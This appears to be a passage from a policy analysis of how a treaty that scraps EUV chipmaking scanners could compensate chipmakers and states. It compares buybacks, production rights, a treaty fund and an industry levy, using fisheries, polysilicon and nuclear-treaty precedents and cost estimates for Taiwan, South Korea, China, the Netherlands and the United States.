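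Compulsion stops an individual company from holding out for a better price, though its government can still hold out by refusing to sign. Companies could also delay by suing, so payment should begin before the lawsuits end, as an advance on whatever a court awards. The law would also have to release chipmakers from their contracts, or their customers would have claims. SK hynix, for example, has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 large cloud companies under long-term agreements.

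Owners could spend the money on replacement machines. Staged payment discourages this only if the remaining instalments are worth more than the replacement would earn. In the cautious case, an EUV scanner earns about $231 million a year. Five equal yearly payments adding up to the price of a new machine would be $56 million each, so an owner who found a replacement could lose every remaining instalment and still profit. Yearly payments that matched lost earnings would remove this incentive at pre-treaty chip prices, but prices would rise after the treaty, and an illegal machine would earn more than before. Staged payments would help, but the treaty would still need inspectors.

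### Buybacks, and who sells first

A buyback lets owners choose whether to sell, usually through an auction. Owners with idle or ageing machines would sell first, so early rounds would look cheap but remove little output. The buyback price would then climb, because each machine scrapped makes the others more valuable. Suppose wafers sell at the cautious price of $10,000, with running costs of $5,000, and scrapping a tenth of the working machines raises the wafer price by 20 percent. The profit on each wafer would rise from $5,000 to $7,000, giving every remaining owner reason to ask for 40 percent more per machine.

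Prices can rise on the expectation of a buyout, so a government that let its scanner buyback plan leak would pay more for every machine. In 2025, for example, China's largest makers of polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, planned to buy out weaker rivals and close their plants. By July, before any plant had closed under the plan, expectations of the buyout had pushed polysilicon futures up nearly 30 percent and the big producers' shares up 35 to 43 percent, according to Caixin Global (2025).

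Owners who kept their scanners could also make up for the lost output. Fishing regulators call this capital stuffing. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* warns that a buyback can fail if the remaining boats become larger or more powerful. If a programme scrapped one scanner in ten, the remaining nine would each need to produce only 11 percent more to cancel the effect. ASML sells upgrades that make installed scanners more productive, and demand for them was strong in the third quarter of 2026, when upgrades and servicing brought in €3.3 billion. A buyback would therefore need a ban on upgrades or a cap on output.

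Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2007), in *Buyback subsidies, the time consistency problem, and the ITQ alternative*, treat owners' expectation of another buyback as a basic weakness of fishing buyback schemes. A government wants owners to believe that there will be no later offer, but it will be tempted to make one if too many boats remain. British Columbia bought out salmon boats five times between 1970 and 2000. After a 2003 buyback of trawlers on the US Pacific coast, some sellers spent the money on new boats, inactive permits and crab pots.

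An auction would hardly work for EUV machines, because their few owners would each know that the buyer needed their machines. The buyer could instead collect binding offers from every owner and pay nobody unless the offers covered, say, 95 percent of capacity. An owner who asked too much would then risk ending the sale for everyone. But a company that preferred to keep its machines could use the same rule to block the programme. Germany avoided this problem by threatening to close the remaining coal plants without payment. With that threat, a buyback is close to compulsory scrapping with compensation, except that owners have some influence on the price. An auction makes more sense for older DUV machines, which have many owners.

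### Credits for chipmakers and for states

Production rights could compensate chipmakers without any public money. Suppose a treaty halved the output of EUV wafers and gave each owner rights to half its past production. If wafer prices rose by half, from $10,000 to $15,000, the profit on each wafer would double from $5,000 to $10,000, so the owner would earn as much as before from half the wafers. Chip buyers would pay about $40 billion a year more for the remaining wafers. American CFC makers received a similar windfall until Congress taxed it.

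An owner with half its old production rights would need only half its scanners, and a treaty could make it scrap the rest before it received any rights. Allocating rights by past output, rather than by number of machines, would remove the incentive to buy machines to claim more rights, provided the reference years ended before anyone knew the rule. The holdout problem would also be smaller, because a company that refused to scrap would have no right to produce. However, the scheme keeps half the industry running, and production rights would be worthless under a treaty that scrapped every machine of a type.

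States could receive chips, access to data centres or lower tariffs. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the nearest model for the first two. As Scher describes it, countries without nuclear weapons gave up building them partly in return for access to nuclear power. A country that scrapped its fabs could likewise get a guaranteed share of the AI chips still in use under monitoring. The main advantage of this share over cash is that it cannot buy a replacement scanner. But it loses value as the chips wear out, so it would compensate a country for only a few years unless some chip production continued.

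A later government could withdraw tariff relief. The relief would also benefit exporters in general, while the losses would fall on a few chipmakers, so the receiving state would still need to compensate them from taxes. Debt relief worked for Ukraine because Ukraine owed Russia for gas. Taiwan, South Korea, China and the Netherlands do not depend on loans from other governments, so debt relief would be of little use to them.

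A state that held out for a larger credit could delay the treaty, as a company can delay a buyback. Publishing one formula for all members, based on past chip output, would be safer than bargaining with each state in turn.

### Three possible payers

The simplest arrangement would make each state compensate the scanner owners on its territory, much as the chemical weapons treaty makes owners of the weapons pay. The states with fabs would then bear the cost. If half of the world's EUV machines were in Taiwan, which is an assumption, the cautious estimate of lost earnings there would be about $150 billion, or roughly a sixth of its annual output. Taiwan would also lose the tax revenue it needed to pay the bill. A state in that position would probably pay late or too little, as the United States did with its telephone carriers, and the scanners would keep running.

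A treaty fund would spread the cost. If the United States and China, the first members of the draft treaty's council, split the cautious estimate of $307 billion equally over ten years, each would pay about $15 billion a year. If the fund instead used the United Nations scale for member states' dues, which the ozone fund adapts, the United States would pay about 22 percent, or $68 billion in all, and China about 20 percent, or $61 billion. Either way, the fund would need about $31 billion a year, more than 130 times the ozone fund's new yearly budget.

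Contributors have an incentive to leave the cost to others. Sælen points out that side payments turn the problem of cooperating on emissions into one of cooperating on payments. Donors are harder to discipline than recipients, because a recipient that breaks the rules loses later payments, while a donor that stops paying saves money. The OPCW's trouble with American arrears is a recent example. Members should therefore deposit the full amount before the first fab closes, with a bank or other institution that releases it as inspectors confirm each step.

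A levy could raise money from the companies that gain when others close. Ireland's beef processors designed one in 2002, after a study found that the country had 20 processors and needed four to six. Companies that stayed in business would pay €2 for each animal up to their usual number and €11 for each additional animal. The money would compensate companies that left, which would have to make their plants unusable, sell them abroad or sell them as spare parts.

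The sums could work for chips. Suppose a treaty scrapped half the EUV fleet and paid the owners $154 billion, the cautious value of their lost earnings. A fund could borrow that sum at 10 percent and repay it over ten years, at $25 billion a year. The other half of the fleet would print about 8.1 million wafers a year, so the levy would be

$25 billion ÷ 8.1 million ≈ $3,100 per wafer.

The remaining chipmakers could afford this if wafer prices rose more than 31 percent from $10,000, which seems likely when half the supply disappears.

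They could not arrange such a levy among themselves, however. The European Court of Justice ruled in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008) that agreements like the Irish one have the object of restricting competition, even if companies make them to rescue a struggling industry. The companies could still ask for an exemption. The court objected partly because the €11 charge discouraged processors from expanding, which is what a chip treaty would be meant to do. pv magazine's *China’s competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026) describes a similar case, in which six companies planned to raise about $7 billion to buy and idle a third of the country's production. The regulator banned agreements on capacity, output and profit-sharing. Governments would therefore need to impose a chip levy by law and exempt it from competition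 rules.

They would also need to do so before offering public money. Norwegian boat owners dropped a plan to finance their own buyback when they learned that the government was prepared to pay.

If a treaty scrapped every EUV machine, no EUV fabs would be left to charge. Owners of existing AI chips would gain, provided the treaty let them keep using the chips, because no new ones would compete with them. A one-time charge of about $15,000 per chip, about half the 2025 price of an H100 processor, would raise $307 billion from the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips. Large cloud companies would pay most of the charge and would resist it, and it would give owners another reason to hide chips.

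### How five states would fare

The table compares the three payers for an EUV-only treaty unless it mentions other machines.

| State | Owner's state pays | Treaty fund pays | Chipmakers pay a levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Largest bill for its size | Largest receipts, through a side arrangement | TSMC receives money for fabs it closes and pays for those it keeps |
| South Korea | Large bill and a large loss of tax | Pays about 2 percent and receives much more | As for Taiwan, with memory prices deciding the outcome |
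| China | No bill; if the treaty adds immersion machines, it compensates its own fabs | Pays about 20 percent and receives nothing unless the treaty adds immersion machines | Its fabs pay if the levy covers DUV wafers |
| Netherlands | Almost no bill, but nothing for ASML | Pays about 1 percent; receives money only if the fund covers suppliers | ASML receives nothing unless the rules include it |
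| United States | Pays Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plant at least what its courts require | Pays about 22 percent and recovers part through its fabs | Its cloud companies pay through higher chip prices |

Taiwan would do far better under a fund than on its own, but the money might not persuade it. Many people there see TSMC as a reason for other countries to defend the island. A payment based on wafers would not compensate Taiwan for losing that protection, just as the fuel deal with Ukraine did not cover the security value of its warheads. A security commitment would have to come from the United States, and China would object to it. Payments could go directly to TSMC, so that China would not have to deal with a government it does not recognise.

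South Korea has the most to gain from holding out. If SK hynix and Samsung's chip business paid tax at about 25 percent on their third-quarter profits, the government would receive roughly $35 billion for those three months. It would lose less than that under the treaty, because the companies could go back to making some memory on DUV machines. A levy would suit South Korea if the treaty left some memory production in place, because customers would bear much of the cost. Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips helps Samsung* (2026) reports that supply will probably trail demand through 2027, and SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030.

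China would lose no machines under an EUV-only treaty and might pay to have its rivals' machines removed. The United States would be unlikely to accept that unless China gave up immersion scanners too. Paying China for them would be awkward. Sælen cites a warning by the political scientist David Victor that Western governments would be wary of financing cleaner energy in Brazil and China, their economic competitors, and chips are a more sensitive subject than power stations. The two countries might do better to each scrap machines in return for the other doing so, compensating their own companies without paying each other. China would then need to see enough value in American restraint, like state B in the top row of the example.

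The Netherlands would be the easiest to overlook because it has few advanced scanners, but it would lose ASML, the company that makes them. ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026. A fund could pay the company to dismantle scanners and certify the work, since it knows the machines better than anyone, but that work would last only a few years. A longer commitment could pay to keep its engineers employed on permitted equipment. This would also serve the fund's purpose, because unemployed scanner engineers would be valuable to anyone trying to build a new machine.

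The United States would pay heavily under all three arrangements. A fund would at least give it influence over when other countries' fabs closed, while compensating only its own companies would destroy a minority of the world's EUV machines.
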